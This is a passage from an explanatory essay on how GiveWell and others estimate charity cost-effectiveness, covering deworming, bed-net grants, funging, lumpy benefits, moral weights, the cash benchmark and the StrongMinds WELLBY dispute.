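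GiveWell had reduced its estimate by 3% to account for jobs that passed from one worker to another. SoGive thought the problem was much bigger, partly because it would help to explain how such small health effects could lead to such large differences in pay. It lowered the multiplier from 0.13 to 0.086 to correct for this, and to 0.072 after other changes. Together, these changes reduced the value of the charities from 12–19 times that of cash to 6–10 times. Nobody has measured how many jobs passed between workers, and SoGive based the size of its correction partly on intuition and said others could reasonably disagree.

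The Happier Lives Institute also looked at whether deworming affected happiness, using a question from the first three surveys that asked whether people were not happy, somewhat happy or very happy. People who had received more deworming were slightly happier than the others at first and slightly less happy later, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The institute concluded that deworming had either no effect on happiness or one too small to estimate, and did not recommend it.

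Critics replied that a three-point scale is too coarse to detect a small change. The institute answered that it had a 98% chance of detecting an effect large enough for deworming to beat StrongMinds, the depression-treatment charity it recommended at the time. That is a reasonable basis for preferring StrongMinds by the institute's own measure, but not much evidence against GiveWell's estimate, since a 1.4% rise in income would barely change how happy people say they are. The result is harder to reconcile with the full 14% rise in consumption.

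### Off the list, then mostly out of the budget

In August 2022, GiveWell removed all four deworming programmes from its Top Charities under stricter criteria, which required a high likelihood of substantial impact. Deworming may well do nothing for income, so it didn't meet that requirement, however good its expected value. GiveWell still rated it as highly cost-effective.

In *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* (Green, 2022), Dan Stein, chief economist at the research organisation IDinsight, called the change a long-overdue clarification. Other experts worried that casual donors would conclude that deworming had stopped working. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues had noticed some donors making the opposite mistake of believing the evidence was stronger than GiveWell did. GiveWell had explained its doubts in its research, but donors got a simpler message from seeing deworming programs on its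 short list of top charities.

Funding continued for a while. Sightsavers (2023) announced $16.9 million for its deworming work on GiveWell's recommendation, with cost-effectiveness at almost double the funding threshold. But by May 2025, GiveWell was recommending only $1.4 million for Deworm the World, which supports government deworming programmes, and had written that it no longer considered deworming a high priority.

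GiveWell's two reasons were that deworming grants took up a lot of staff time for the money involved, and that it had lost confidence in the value of continuing programmes that had already succeeded. In Kenya, the share of children with intestinal worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22. GiveWell's model assumes that infections would return to their pre-programme level if funding stopped. If they wouldn't, the model overstates what another year of pills achieves. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) had already acknowledged that cost-effectiveness was not the basis for its decision in every location.

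The 2025 grant pays for a final year of support in Kenya and one Pakistani province, and continues support in four Nigerian states where worms are still fairly common. GiveWell had earlier estimated that the Nigerian work was 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and chose not to update that figure because it wanted to spend less time on deworming. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) put past grants in India at about 10 times the benchmark.

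GiveWell is withdrawing mainly because surveys found fewer worms and its researchers have better uses for their time. None of the published critiques led to the decision. The decay correction lowered the estimate by 10%, and GiveWell never adopted SoGive's larger discount in the model SoGive reviewed. GiveWell's main worry about Kenya is that infections will return. It gives a 65% chance that the Kenyan government will pay for some deworming or monitoring in 2028 if Deworm the World leaves and no other partner replaces it.

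## Estimating what one more donation achieves

GiveWell cut back on deworming partly because it was no longer sure what another year of pills would add. It has to estimate what every grant would add. At their simplest, its models multiply the number of people a dollar reaches by the harm the problem does to them and by the share of that harm the programme prevents. GiveWell then adjusts the result for other benefits, weaknesses in the charity's delivery and money that other funders would have spent.

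### A net campaign, step by step

In August 2025, GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to distribute 4.4 million nets in Ituri, an insecure province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell published the main steps of its calculation in July 2026. The last column shows the result of multiplying them together.

| Step | GiveWell's estimate | Result so far |
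|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $24 | 400,000 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 304,000 additional children |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 456,000 years of protection |
| Yearly death rate linked to malaria | 1.1% | 5,000 deaths expected |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 50% | 2,500 deaths averted |

Dividing the grant by 2,500 gives about $3,800 for each young child saved. The $24 covers nets and delivery, but this grant paid only for delivery. An earlier GiveWell grant was already paying for the nets, so GiveWell credits each grant with its share of the campaign.

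Reaching a child costs $24, although a net costs only about $5. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* explains why, using a June 2024 grant in the same country. Each net cost about $2.38 to buy and $3.10 to deliver, but families used only three quarters of them, and most of the people sleeping under them were over five. GiveWell therefore had to pay for about four nets, or $22, to protect one young child.

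The nets also wear out long before the next campaign. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, more than 80% of children under one in the DRC sleep under a net just after a campaign. That share falls to about 50% after two years and about 20% after three.

The death rate matters more than any other input. GiveWell thinks it could easily be as low as 0.44% or as high as 1.8%, which would put the campaign at 6 or 25 times the benchmark, respectively. Researchers have few direct counts of malaria deaths in the country, so GiveWell combines other people's estimates. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), which covers a later and much larger grant, GiveWell averaged three estimates of the share of children who die before the age of five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) and judged that malaria contributes to 56% of those deaths. It reached the same 56%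 for Sierra Leone, where researchers took tissue samples from 294 dead children and found that malaria was among the causes of 43% of the deaths. GiveWell considers the two figures broadly similar and says its own could be off by 30% either way.

The choice of sources can greatly change a result. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, about a $96 million grant from December 2024, reports that its researchers' estimate of malaria deaths in Chad rose by 72% when they looked beyond the one database they had mostly relied on.

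### From deaths averted to a multiple of the benchmark

GiveWell values the young lives saved in Ituri at 9 times the benchmark, using moral weights. These lives make up only 63% of the benefits it models. Deaths averted among older people make up 17%, and higher incomes in adulthood about 21%. (GiveWell estimates that each case of malaria prevented in childhood raises adult income by 0.6% for 40 years, based on what happened after malaria eradication campaigns in the Americas and India.) Dividing 9 by 0.63 gives 14.3, and GiveWell then makes four percentage adjustments:

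14.3 × 1.53 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 16

The 1.53 adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks that the main model leaves out. The 0.75 subtracts 25% for problems with the charity's work. For example, GiveWell worried that more nets would go missing in a province where few monitors can travel. The last two numbers adjust for effects on other funders' spending.

The campaign's final estimate is 16 times the benchmark, or $3,700 per life saved at any age. Without the 53% addition, it would be about 10 times the benchmark, still above the funding bar. Donors who have read about the trials of nets may not realise how much of the final figure comes from outside those trials.

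### Money that other funders would have spent

GiveWell calls the displacement of other people's money *funging*, from "fungible". If the Global Fund would have paid for a campaign anyway, GiveWell's grant only frees the Global Fund to spend that money elsewhere. GiveWell put the chance of this in Ituri at 5%, down from 15% before the United States cut foreign aid. Six months after the grant, Global Fund staff said they might be able to keep their original commitments in the country. Those commitments had never included Ituri, but the change shows that such a forecast can go out of date within months.

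GiveWell makes these forecasts by talking to the other funders and looking at how their spending has changed. It can't observe what they would have done without its grant. For Zambia, it estimated a 25% chance of funging but said the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

The freed money isn't wasted, which makes funging less costly than it sounds. GiveWell estimates that the Global Fund's average programme is about 5 times as cost-effective as giving cash. Suppose a net campaign is worth 16 times the benchmark and there is a 25% chance that the Global Fund would have paid for it. The grant is then worth

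(0.75 × 16) + (0.25 × 5) = 13.25

times the benchmark, a loss of 17% instead of 25%. GiveWell's real discount for Chad, where it also put the chance at 25%, was 16%.

The discount varies widely between places. A 2023 model for nets in Uganda applied a 33% discount. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* describes Ondo in Nigeria as an "orphan state" that no other major funder of net campaigns supports, so there was little money to displace. A donor can do more good in such a place even if each net costs somewhat more.

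GiveWell's biggest grant so far shows how much displacement can matter. In May 2026 it approved $276 million to buy 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it counts only 46 million of them as additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. GiveWell now expects the Fund to spend the same amount on delivery alone, so some of the new nets replace ones the Fund would have bought. The foundation pays a little over $2 for each net, but GiveWell calculates that each additional net costs $6.

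GiveWell will provide roughly two thirds of the money for net campaigns in the country from 2027 to 2029. It worries that other funders will respond by spending less on malaria there, in this round or later ones. When it made its December 2024 grant, it considered only whether someone else would have paid for those campaigns, and acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly considered how its grants might change other funders' plans over the longer term. GiveWell has more reason to worry about this as it grows, because the Global Fund considers other donors' expected spending when it divides its money between countries.

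### Which programme a gift really pays for

In GiveWell's invented example, the Against Malaria Foundation saves lives at $5,000 each with its first $1 million and at $8,000 each with the next $2 million, or about $6,700 on average. Suppose that 3,000 people gave $1,000 each. If any one of them had kept the money, the foundation would have bought fewer nets for the area where saving a life costs $8,000, so each gift saved an eighth of a life. Counted this way, the 3,000 gifts add up to 375 lives, but together the donors saved 450. The $8,000 figure is the right one for someone deciding whether to give, while the average is right for judging what all the donors achieved together.

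GiveWell models the effect of pools of money, usually for one programme in one country or region, rather than of each dollar. In April 2024 it thought that seasonal malaria medicine did roughly twice as much good per dollar in Burkina Faso as in Chad. If Malaria Consortium planned to spend its next $5 million in Burkina Faso and the $5 million after that in Chad, donors would ideally see the Burkina Faso estimate until the first $5 million had arrived, then the Chad estimate. GiveWell thinks such frequent changes would confuse people, so it publishes the average cost-effectiveness of past grants. It expects future grants to become less cost-effective over time.

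The gap could be large. GiveWell intends to fund everything it finds above its funding bar. If it can, it will fund the best programmes with or without one more donor, and the extra gift will pay for something near 6 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. At that level, a net campaign with the same mix of benefits as Ituri's would cost about $9,900 per life saved instead of $3,700. The gift would still do a lot of good for the money, but less than a donor who had read only the published averages would expect.

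Choosing a particular charity doesn't avoid the problem. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, it has $15 million to spend. Its best option is vitamin A supplements from Helen Keller Intl, which needs $5 million for them, and its next best is nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs $20 million. If a donor sends $50 to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A, GiveWell gives it $50 less and gives the Against Malaria Foundation $50 more, so the donation in effect pays for nets. GiveWell leaves this kind of funging out of its published cost per life saved.

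IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, went further in 2016 by publishing an argument that small donors were really giving money to large ones. The reasoning was that large donors such as Good Ventures had far more money than the top charities could use and would fill any gap that individuals left. This seems less true now that GiveWell can find uses for around $1 billion a year, but the argument still partly applies. Coefficient Giving (2026) provided $212 million of the $276 million for nets, and GiveWell's donors provided the other $64 million. If small donors had given more, Coefficient Giving might have paid less and spent the difference elsewhere.

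*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a post on an effective altruism forum, tells donors that the grant hasn't made the Against Malaria Foundation "full", since the grant covers only one country for three years. The post says the grant affects when the foundation will spend a new gift.

### When more money achieves nothing until it achieves everything

GiveWell bases its calculation for Nigeria on a grant of $1 million, a size it calls "arbitrary". The size is arbitrary because the calculation gives the same cost per life for $1,000 or $10 million. Assuming a constant cost is reasonable for nets, at least within one region, because the thousandth net protects about as many people as the first.

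Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that many worthwhile projects don't work this way. They describe a farmer, Mnemosyne, who wants to clear her field of a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. She achieves nothing alone, but the lump moves when her wife Scathach joins in. Scathach seems to have done the whole job and Mnemosyne none of it, although each needed the other. If Mnemosyne judged future workers by what the first one achieved, she would never hire anybody, and the other lumps would never be cleared.

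Game theorists can divide the credit using the *Shapley value*. They list every order in which the participants could have arrived, work out what each person added in each order, and average each person's results. Mnemosyne and Scathach each add nothing if they arrive first and one lifted lump if they arrive second, so each has a value of (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or half a lump.

The Ituri campaign was also a lump, because it could protect people only if someone paid for both the nets and their delivery. GiveWell's earlier funding for the nets had been conditional on someone paying for delivery. GiveWell counted a dollar for either purpose as equally valuable, which is close to what the Shapley value implies. It could do this because it knew what a complete campaign would cost.

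Côté and Steuwer are more concerned with customs that are hard for a family to abandon alone. In some communities men refuse to marry women who have not undergone genital cutting, and women have few prospects outside marriage. A mother who spares her daughter may therefore leave her worse off, even if every family would prefer the practice to end. Once enough families stop together, an uncut girl no longer has trouble finding a husband, and the remaining families have little reason to continue. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up.

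A charity that persuades families one at a time may do no measurable good, or even some harm, until it has persuaded enough of them. The decision of the last family needed then appears to produce the entire benefit. Côté and Steuwer call such benefits *lumpy*. If an evaluator assesses the campaign when it has persuaded only half the families it needs, it will look like a waste of money.

In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi makes a related criticism of the assumption of diminishing returns, under which the best uses of money come first. That holds in GiveWell's example of the $5,000 and $8,000 areas, but a campaign against a custom can get its best results last.

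Côté and Steuwer accuse evaluators of assuming that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one did. GiveWell works somewhat differently now, since its Ituri estimate starts from local death rates and a forecast of bed net use. But it still assumes the benefits will grow in proportion to the money, so the objection applies to any model built this way.

### Why nobody can calculate the shares

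Using the Shapley value for a campaign against genital cutting requires knowing what every possible group of participants could achieve. That depends on how many families must stop before the rest follow, and nobody knows that number in advance. Past cases are little help in estimating it. China was the only country that practised footbinding, so campaigners there had no earlier success to learn from. The number may also depend on religion and local attitudes, so a success in one country may be little guide to the number in another.

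Some lumpy projects are much easier to estimate. A water treatment plant provides no clean water until it is finished, but engineers can estimate what it will cost to build, and once it is running it provides about the same amount of clean water each day.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators have no reliable way to compare bed nets with campaigns against harmful customs, such as the work of Girls Not Brides to end child marriage, and that donors may reasonably choose either. They would still advise against giving to wealthy universities. Among campaigns, they suggest favouring those that are well organised and use methods likely to speed up change, such as publicising polls that show how many people privately want it.

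Even a correct Shapley value might be less useful to donors than Côté and Steuwer suggest. Suppose 10,000 people give the same amount to a campaign and it succeeds. Each gets one ten-thousandth of the credit, even if the campaign raised so much that it would have succeeded without any single gift. That share helps the donors judge whether the campaign was a good use of their combined money, but an individual can't use it to work out whether one more gift would change anything.

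### Multiplying the chance by the gain

A donor who doesn't know where the threshold lies can still estimate the chance that a gift will cross it, and multiply that chance by the size of the gain. Philosophers including Peter Singer and Derek Parfit have defended this way of thinking about collective problems such as voting and shopping. Suppose a shop orders one fewer crate of 25 chickens each time 25 customers stop buying chicken. A customer who stops has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the smaller order and preventing the sale of 25 chickens, which averages out to one chicken per customer.

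The same reasoning applies to donations. In a hypothetical campaign, ending a custom would do as much good as $100 million spent at the benchmark. Other people will give $4 million regardless, and a donor is considering adding $1,000. The value of the gift depends on the total cost the donor believes is needed to reach the threshold. The table treats every amount within each range as equally likely.

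| Total cost of reaching the threshold | Chance that the $1,000 is decisive | Expected value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| From $0 to $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times the benchmark |
| From $0 to $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | Equal to the benchmark |
| From $3 million to $5 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50 times the benchmark |
| From $8 million to $10 million | None | Nothing |

The method works well with a range of $0 to $10 million. The gift is worth 10 times the benchmark, which is also the average return if donors paid the full $10 million. The donor doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold is.

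Choosing the range is harder. A donor who knows almost nothing about the custom has no good reason to prefer $10 million to $100 million as the upper limit, and that choice changes the answer tenfold. A version of Côté and Steuwer's complaint therefore still holds, because donors can always do the multiplication but may have no evidence for one of the two numbers. This matters less when the gain is so large that the gift looks good under any plausible range.

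When the threshold lies between $8 million and $10 million, the gift achieves nothing, even though the campaign is as good as before. Someone with $6 million could bring the total to $10 million, guarantee success and do about 17 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. A donor with $1,000 has no chance of being decisive unless the gift encourages others to give. Projects with such thresholds therefore suit foundations, or small donors who pool their money in a fund large enough to close the gap.

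In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Budolfson argues that Singer, Parfit and others were wrong to rely on such averages. The philosopher Richard Chappell responds to this kind of argument in two blog posts. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses Budolfson's point that people may know about buffers in a supply chain. A shopper who knows that the shop routinely throws away unsold chickens can be confident that one purchase is far from a threshold, so the 1 in 25 figure is much too high.

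In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell replies that such facts often count against the group as well as the individual. If shoppers would have to give up an enormous number of chickens to get past the buffer, it might not be worthwhile even if they all acted together. By the same reasoning, if the invented campaign needs at least $8 million and could never raise more than $5 million, nobody should give to it. His reply doesn't help when donors could raise the $10 million between them, but each expects the others to stop at $4 million. Each donor then has a good reason not to give, so the group misses an excellent opportunity.

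### Hidden zeros

Budolfson and Spears apply this worry directly to charity rankings. They split the effect of a donation into three factors, which can be written as:

good per dollar donated = good per unit of activity × activity per dollar of budget × budget per dollar donated

If any of the three factors is zero, the donation achieves nothing. Evaluators put most of their effort into what a programme does and what it costs. Budolfson and Spears suspect that the last factor is the most likely to be zero, because a donation doesn't always increase a charity's budget.

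Suppose a foundation has promised to top up a bed-net charity's budget to exactly $10 million. If a donor gives $1,000, the foundation gives $1,000 less, and the charity still has $10 million. The donation therefore buys no extra nets, however good the charity is.

The charity then gains nothing from the donation, but the donation may still do good elsewhere, because the foundation has another $1,000 to spend. If the foundation spends it on something 5 times as good as the benchmark, the donor's $1,000 has done 5 times as much good as the benchmark. The donation is wasted only if the foundation leaves the money idle or spends it on something useless, and it does harm if the foundation spends it on something harmful. Budolfson and Spears's point is therefore most worrying when donors know little about the funder filling the charity's funding gap.

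GiveWell's donors know more than most donors because both GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish their grants. If Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures keep to the fixed $4.5 billion they have promised for 2026 to 2028, a gift to GiveWell's pooled funds in those years will add to that money instead of replacing part of it.

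## Putting lives, health and income on one scale

A donor could know exactly what one more donation to each charity would achieve and still not know where to give. One gift might prevent a child's death from malaria. Another might double what a few families can buy, or treat several children for clubfoot, a condition present at birth that causes pain and makes it hard to walk. No trial can show which is best. GiveWell compares such outcomes using its moral weights, assigning a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and measuring everything else in that unit (GiveWell, 2025).

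Preventing a newborn's death is worth 84 units. The value peaks at 134 for children aged five to nine and falls gradually to 12 for people over 80. Preventing a year of disability is worth 2.3 units, multiplied by the severity of the condition.

Suppose one programme saves the lives of 100 one-year-olds and another corrects clubfoot in 100 children. At 127 units each, the lives saved are worth 12,700 units. For clubfoot, GiveWell multiplies 100 children by a severity of 0.237 (on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death), by 50 years of benefit and by 2.3, which gives about 2,725 units. By this calculation, saving a one-year-old's life is worth about 4.7 times as much as correcting a case of clubfoot.

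Saving a life also costs more than correcting a case of clubfoot. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives a very rough estimate that $10,000 would correct clubfoot in eight children or prevent two deaths from malaria. At four times the cost and 4.7 times the value, saving lives comes out slightly ahead. But GiveWell (2020) records that a year of disability had counted for 3.3 units in 2019. At that value, a life would be worth only about 3.2 corrected cases, and treating clubfoot would come out ahead. GiveWell calculated the newer figure without asking people about illness. For each age from ten upwards, it divided the value of preventing a death by the years of life remaining, then averaged the results.

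### What the funding bar pays for

A dollar spent at the benchmark produces about 0.003 units of value. The current bar is six times the benchmark, so a grant must produce about 0.018 units per dollar. Dividing an outcome's moral weight by 0.018 gives the most GiveWell would normally pay for that outcome if the programme had no other effects.

| Outcome | Moral weight | Highest cost at a bar of 6 |
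|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | $56 |
| Preventing a year of disability at full severity | 2.3 | $130 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 | $4,700 |
| Preventing the death of a child aged one to four | 127 | $7,100 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 | $7,400 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 | $4,800 |

So GiveWell would pay roughly $7,000 to save a young child's life. When the bar was 8, the same calculation gave about $5,300. Most life-saving programmes also prevent illness or raise later income, so they can cost more per life saved and still meet the bar.

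The bar is harder to meet for programmes that raise incomes. Giving someone enough cash to double their consumption for a year costs about $333, six times the maximum cost under the bar. To qualify, a programme has to generate much more income than it costs, for instance by building a footbridge that helps a whole area earn more for years.

### The benchmark and the value of cash

The $333 comes from how the benchmark is defined. GiveWell estimates the cost of doubling consumption for a person living on $2.15 a day, or about $785 a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Prices are lower in poor countries, so the doubling costs less than $785 in unadjusted dollars.

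Until November 2025, the benchmark was GiveWell's estimate of the good done by GiveDirectly's main programme, which makes a single payment of about $1,000 to each household in poor African villages. GiveWell rated other programmes as multiples of this benchmark, which it called "cash". GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) raised the estimate for GiveDirectly to 3 to 4 times its earlier value. If GiveWell had kept this programme as its unit, every other programme's score would have fallen by the same factor, even though those programmes had not changed. GiveWell instead kept the unit at about 0.003 and redefined it as the direct benefit of extra consumption, leaving out better health and any gains to neighbours.

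GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) breaks down the new estimate. The table shows how much GiveWell estimates $1 million would achieve in Rwanda, which is 3.3 times the old figure.

| Benefit | Units of value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' own consumption | 5,736 | 52% |
| Consumption of people nearby who got no cash | 3,630 | 33% |
| Deaths of young children prevented | 837 | 8% |
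| Other effects | 818 | 7% |

Gains to neighbours account for much of the increase. Recipients spend money in nearby shops, and the owners then spend more too. In western Kenya, Egger and colleagues (2022) found that these gains came to about 180% of the recipients' own. GiveWell thought this surprisingly large, noted that the estimate was imprecise and at odds with earlier ones, and used 60% to 70% instead. It also halved an estimate by Walker and colleagues (2025) that cash cut deaths of under-fives by 45%. This has little effect on the total, because cash is an expensive way to save lives. It costs a lot per household and isn't aimed at the children most likely to die.

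GiveWell could still be too pessimistic about GiveDirectly, which would come out at about 4 to 6 times the benchmark if GiveWell took the Kenyan result for neighbours at face value, or if it used preliminary data showing that recipients' gains last longer than it assumed. But the gains to neighbours could be smaller in poorer and more remote places, which a large trial in Malawi is testing. GiveWell hasn't yet worked out whether to count similar gains for health programmes that raise incomes.

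GiveDirectly (2024) welcomed the new estimate, which didn't change where GiveWell sent its money but does change what the scores mean to donors. By that estimate, GiveWell's average grant in 2025, at 16 times the benchmark, did only about 4 to 5 times as much good per dollar as a gift to GiveDirectly. A grant at GiveWell's funding bar of 6 times the benchmark does 1.5 to 2 times as much. Older claims that a programme was 10 times as good as cash relied on the earlier, lower estimate.

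### Whose values the weights reflect

In 2008 GiveWell preferred to let donors decide how to weigh lives, health and income against each other. It later asked its staff for their moral weights and combined the results. Staff knew the research well but had little insight into the lives of the people the programmes served, and the weights shifted as employees came and went. By August 2019, GiveWell valued preventing an older person's death almost twice as much as preventing a young child's.

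GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya (GiveWell, *Research on Moral Weights*, 2019). Surveyors asked them to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. On average, people said they would pay $204 for the medicine for a young child and $169 for someone older. Dividing $204 by the 5 in 1,000 reduction in risk gives a value of about $41,000 for a young child's life.

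People also chose between programmes that saved more lives and programmes that gave more families $1,000. As surveyors raised the total amount of cash, 54% eventually switched to cash. Another 38% always chose to save children's lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash, and 8% always chose cash. The answers of the 38% greatly increased the average value placed on a life.

| Source of the weights | Death of a child under five | Death of an older person | Child relative to older person |
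|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 | 0.6 |
| Survey, paying for medicine | 143 | 118 | 1.2 |
| Survey, choosing programmes | 318 | 167 | 1.9 |
| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (malaria deaths) | 117 | 83 | 1.4 |
| GiveWell, since 2021 (malaria deaths) | 116 | 73 | 1.6 |

Respondents valued children's lives more highly than GiveWell's staff had, and lives in general more highly compared with income. GiveWell adjusted its values toward the survey's on both points but stopped well short of them, because it doubted that the answers showed what people really wanted. Only about 34% of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk. In a pilot, making an imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay for it. The value of life calculated from the better vaccine would therefore be about one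 fifteenth of the value calculated from the weaker one, which would reduce a weight of 143 to about 10. People may also have felt that choosing cash over a child's life would look callous.

In 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, partly because the survey couldn't distinguish a newborn from a one-year-old. In setting its values by age, it gave 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to years of life lost, and 10% to the views of one staff member, who stood in for the rest. GiveWell didn't ask the donors to compare lives with income. It kept that trade-off roughly unchanged by making the values for younger and older malaria deaths average 100. The later drop from 83 to 73 reflects newer data on the ages at which people die of malaria, not a change in anyone's values.

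IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that GiveWell may be among the world's most democratic private foundations, which seems generous. The survey did help persuade GiveWell to double the value of a child's life relative to income. But GiveWell chose a lower value than either survey method had produced, and wealthy donors, most of them men, had the most influence on how it valued lives at different ages.

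IDinsight tried to improve the survey in 2025, with pilots in Kenya and India. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that giving people more time to think, checking their understanding more carefully and rewarding honest answers did not make the results more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said no number of cash transfers would make up for one child's life. When the choice was between cash and a young woman's access to family planning, nearly everyone refused to trade. IDinsight concluded that the 2019 questions about paying for medicine were still the best available for comparing lives with income. The Kenyan results were close to the earlier ones, so the refusals are probably not due to chance. But GiveWell can't derive a number from them, because treating a life as worth more than any amount of cash would rule out spending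 on income while any life remained to be saved.

Other funders' values are broadly similar to GiveWell's, though the estimates behind them vary very widely. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* cites studies in which people would give up from six months' to ten years' income for one more healthy year. Coefficient Giving uses two years' income, which on its assumptions makes a healthy year worth about 2.9 doublings of income, compared with GiveWell's 2.3.

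GiveWell says its current approach to comparing lives, health and income isn't satisfactory and grew out of "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". In *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, a 2026 GiveWell podcast, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld says these comparisons raise philosophical questions that GiveWell has no particular advantage in answering.

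### Life satisfaction and the StrongMinds dispute

The Happier Lives Institute wants evaluators to compare outcomes by how satisfied people are with their lives, instead of asking people what they would trade. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposed valuing both a doubled income and a child's life in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one year. GiveWell sees advantages in this approach because life satisfaction gives it an independent check on its weights, and new research can change the results. The drawbacks are that people may tell surveyors what they think the surveyors want to hear, and that most trials of therapy measure depression, so researchers have to convert the results to life satisfaction.

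The Happier Lives Institute and GiveWell have argued most about StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. In 2021 the Institute estimated that StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, with a range from 4 to 24. By 2022 its estimates were 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 for StrongMinds and 8 for GiveDirectly. GiveWell examined the calculation in March 2023 and estimated 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 for StrongMinds.

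| Step | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement in depression, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra discounts for bias and larger scale | None | Multiply by 0.51 |
| Multiplier for how long the benefit lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier for benefits to the rest of the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
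| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

The largest disagreement was over how much therapy helps the rest of the household. The institute assumed that each family member gained 53% as much as the person in therapy, based on three small studies of families in which a child had been seriously ill or in an accident. GiveWell thought such children might be unusually dependent on the parent being treated, and guessed 15%. A blogger had also noticed that the parents' depression had got worse, not better, in one of the studies. Correcting that error lowered the institute's figure to 38%, and McGuire, one of its researchers, put the new total at 62 WELLBYs per $1,000.

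In its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the Happier Lives Institute objected that GiveWell's lower figure for StrongMinds came from adjustments by GiveWell's researchers, not new evidence. The Institute thought about half of the reduction was well supported or at least plausible, but it disagreed with the cut to household benefits and saw no evidence for the shorter duration of effects.

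The institute's later work mostly moved towards GiveWell's position. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) now assumes that household members gain 16% as much as the recipient, and estimates 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated, compared with GiveWell's earlier figures of 15% and 1.8. The institute still estimates 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, because it puts the cost at $45 per person instead of $105. The $45 covers only StrongMinds' own spending, but partner organisations, many of them working with government health workers and teachers, now provide 78% of the therapy. If the partners would otherwise have used that time well, the full cost is higher.

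The evidence about StrongMinds' own programme is also weak. Baird and colleagues (2024) tested a version of it in Uganda and found only a small effect. The institute gives this trial 20% of the weight in its estimate, because the clients were adolescents, the group leaders were inexperienced, and 44% of participants never attended a session. These are fair reasons for caution about the result, but an ordinary programme can also have low attendance and weak supervision as it expands through new partners.

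### Where life becomes worth living

Comparing StrongMinds with bed nets in WELLBYs also requires a value for saving a life. The usual formula is:

WELLBYs from preventing a death = (average life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life gained

The *neutral point* is the satisfaction score at which being alive is no better for a person than not existing. The institute assumed that preventing a death costs $3,000 and adds 50 years of life at an average satisfaction of 4.95 out of 10. It added about 6.4 WELLBYs per $1,000 for the grief that families avoid and for higher incomes. The table shows the results for different neutral points.

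| Neutral point | WELLBYs from preventing one death | WELLBYs per $1,000 spent on nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 223 | 81 |
| 2 | 148 | 56 |
| 3 | 98 | 39 |
| 4 | 48 | 22 |
| 5 | −3 | 6 |

If StrongMinds produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, nets do more good than therapy unless the neutral point is above about 4.3. At the newer figure of 40, that threshold falls to just below 3. GiveWell sets the neutral point at 0.5, close to the average answer of 0.56 from a group of 70 people in IDinsight's 2019 survey. The institute complained that GiveWell had chosen the assumptions most favourable to saving lives without telling readers that other reasonable ones would reverse the ranking.

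A neutral point of 5 is hard to accept, since it implies that the average person in these communities would be no worse off dead. A value of 2 or 3 is harder to rule out, because few people have been asked where they would place it. The formula also assumes that death is bad because it takes away good life. Anyone who agrees with the philosopher Epicurus that death isn't bad for the person who dies would count only the 6.4 WELLBYs for grief and income, which is less than the 8 for giving cash.

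In 2023 GiveWell reached the same conclusion using both of its measures. StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grants in WELLBYs, and about 20% using GiveWell's moral weights. The comparison is closer now, even with a neutral point of 0.5. GiveWell estimated that nets produced 70 WELLBYs per $1,000, for grants 10 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. At the current bar of 6 times the benchmark, that becomes 42, almost the same as the institute's estimate of 40 for StrongMinds. Most of GiveWell's grants are well above the bar, so this doesn't make therapy as cost-effective as a typical net campaign.

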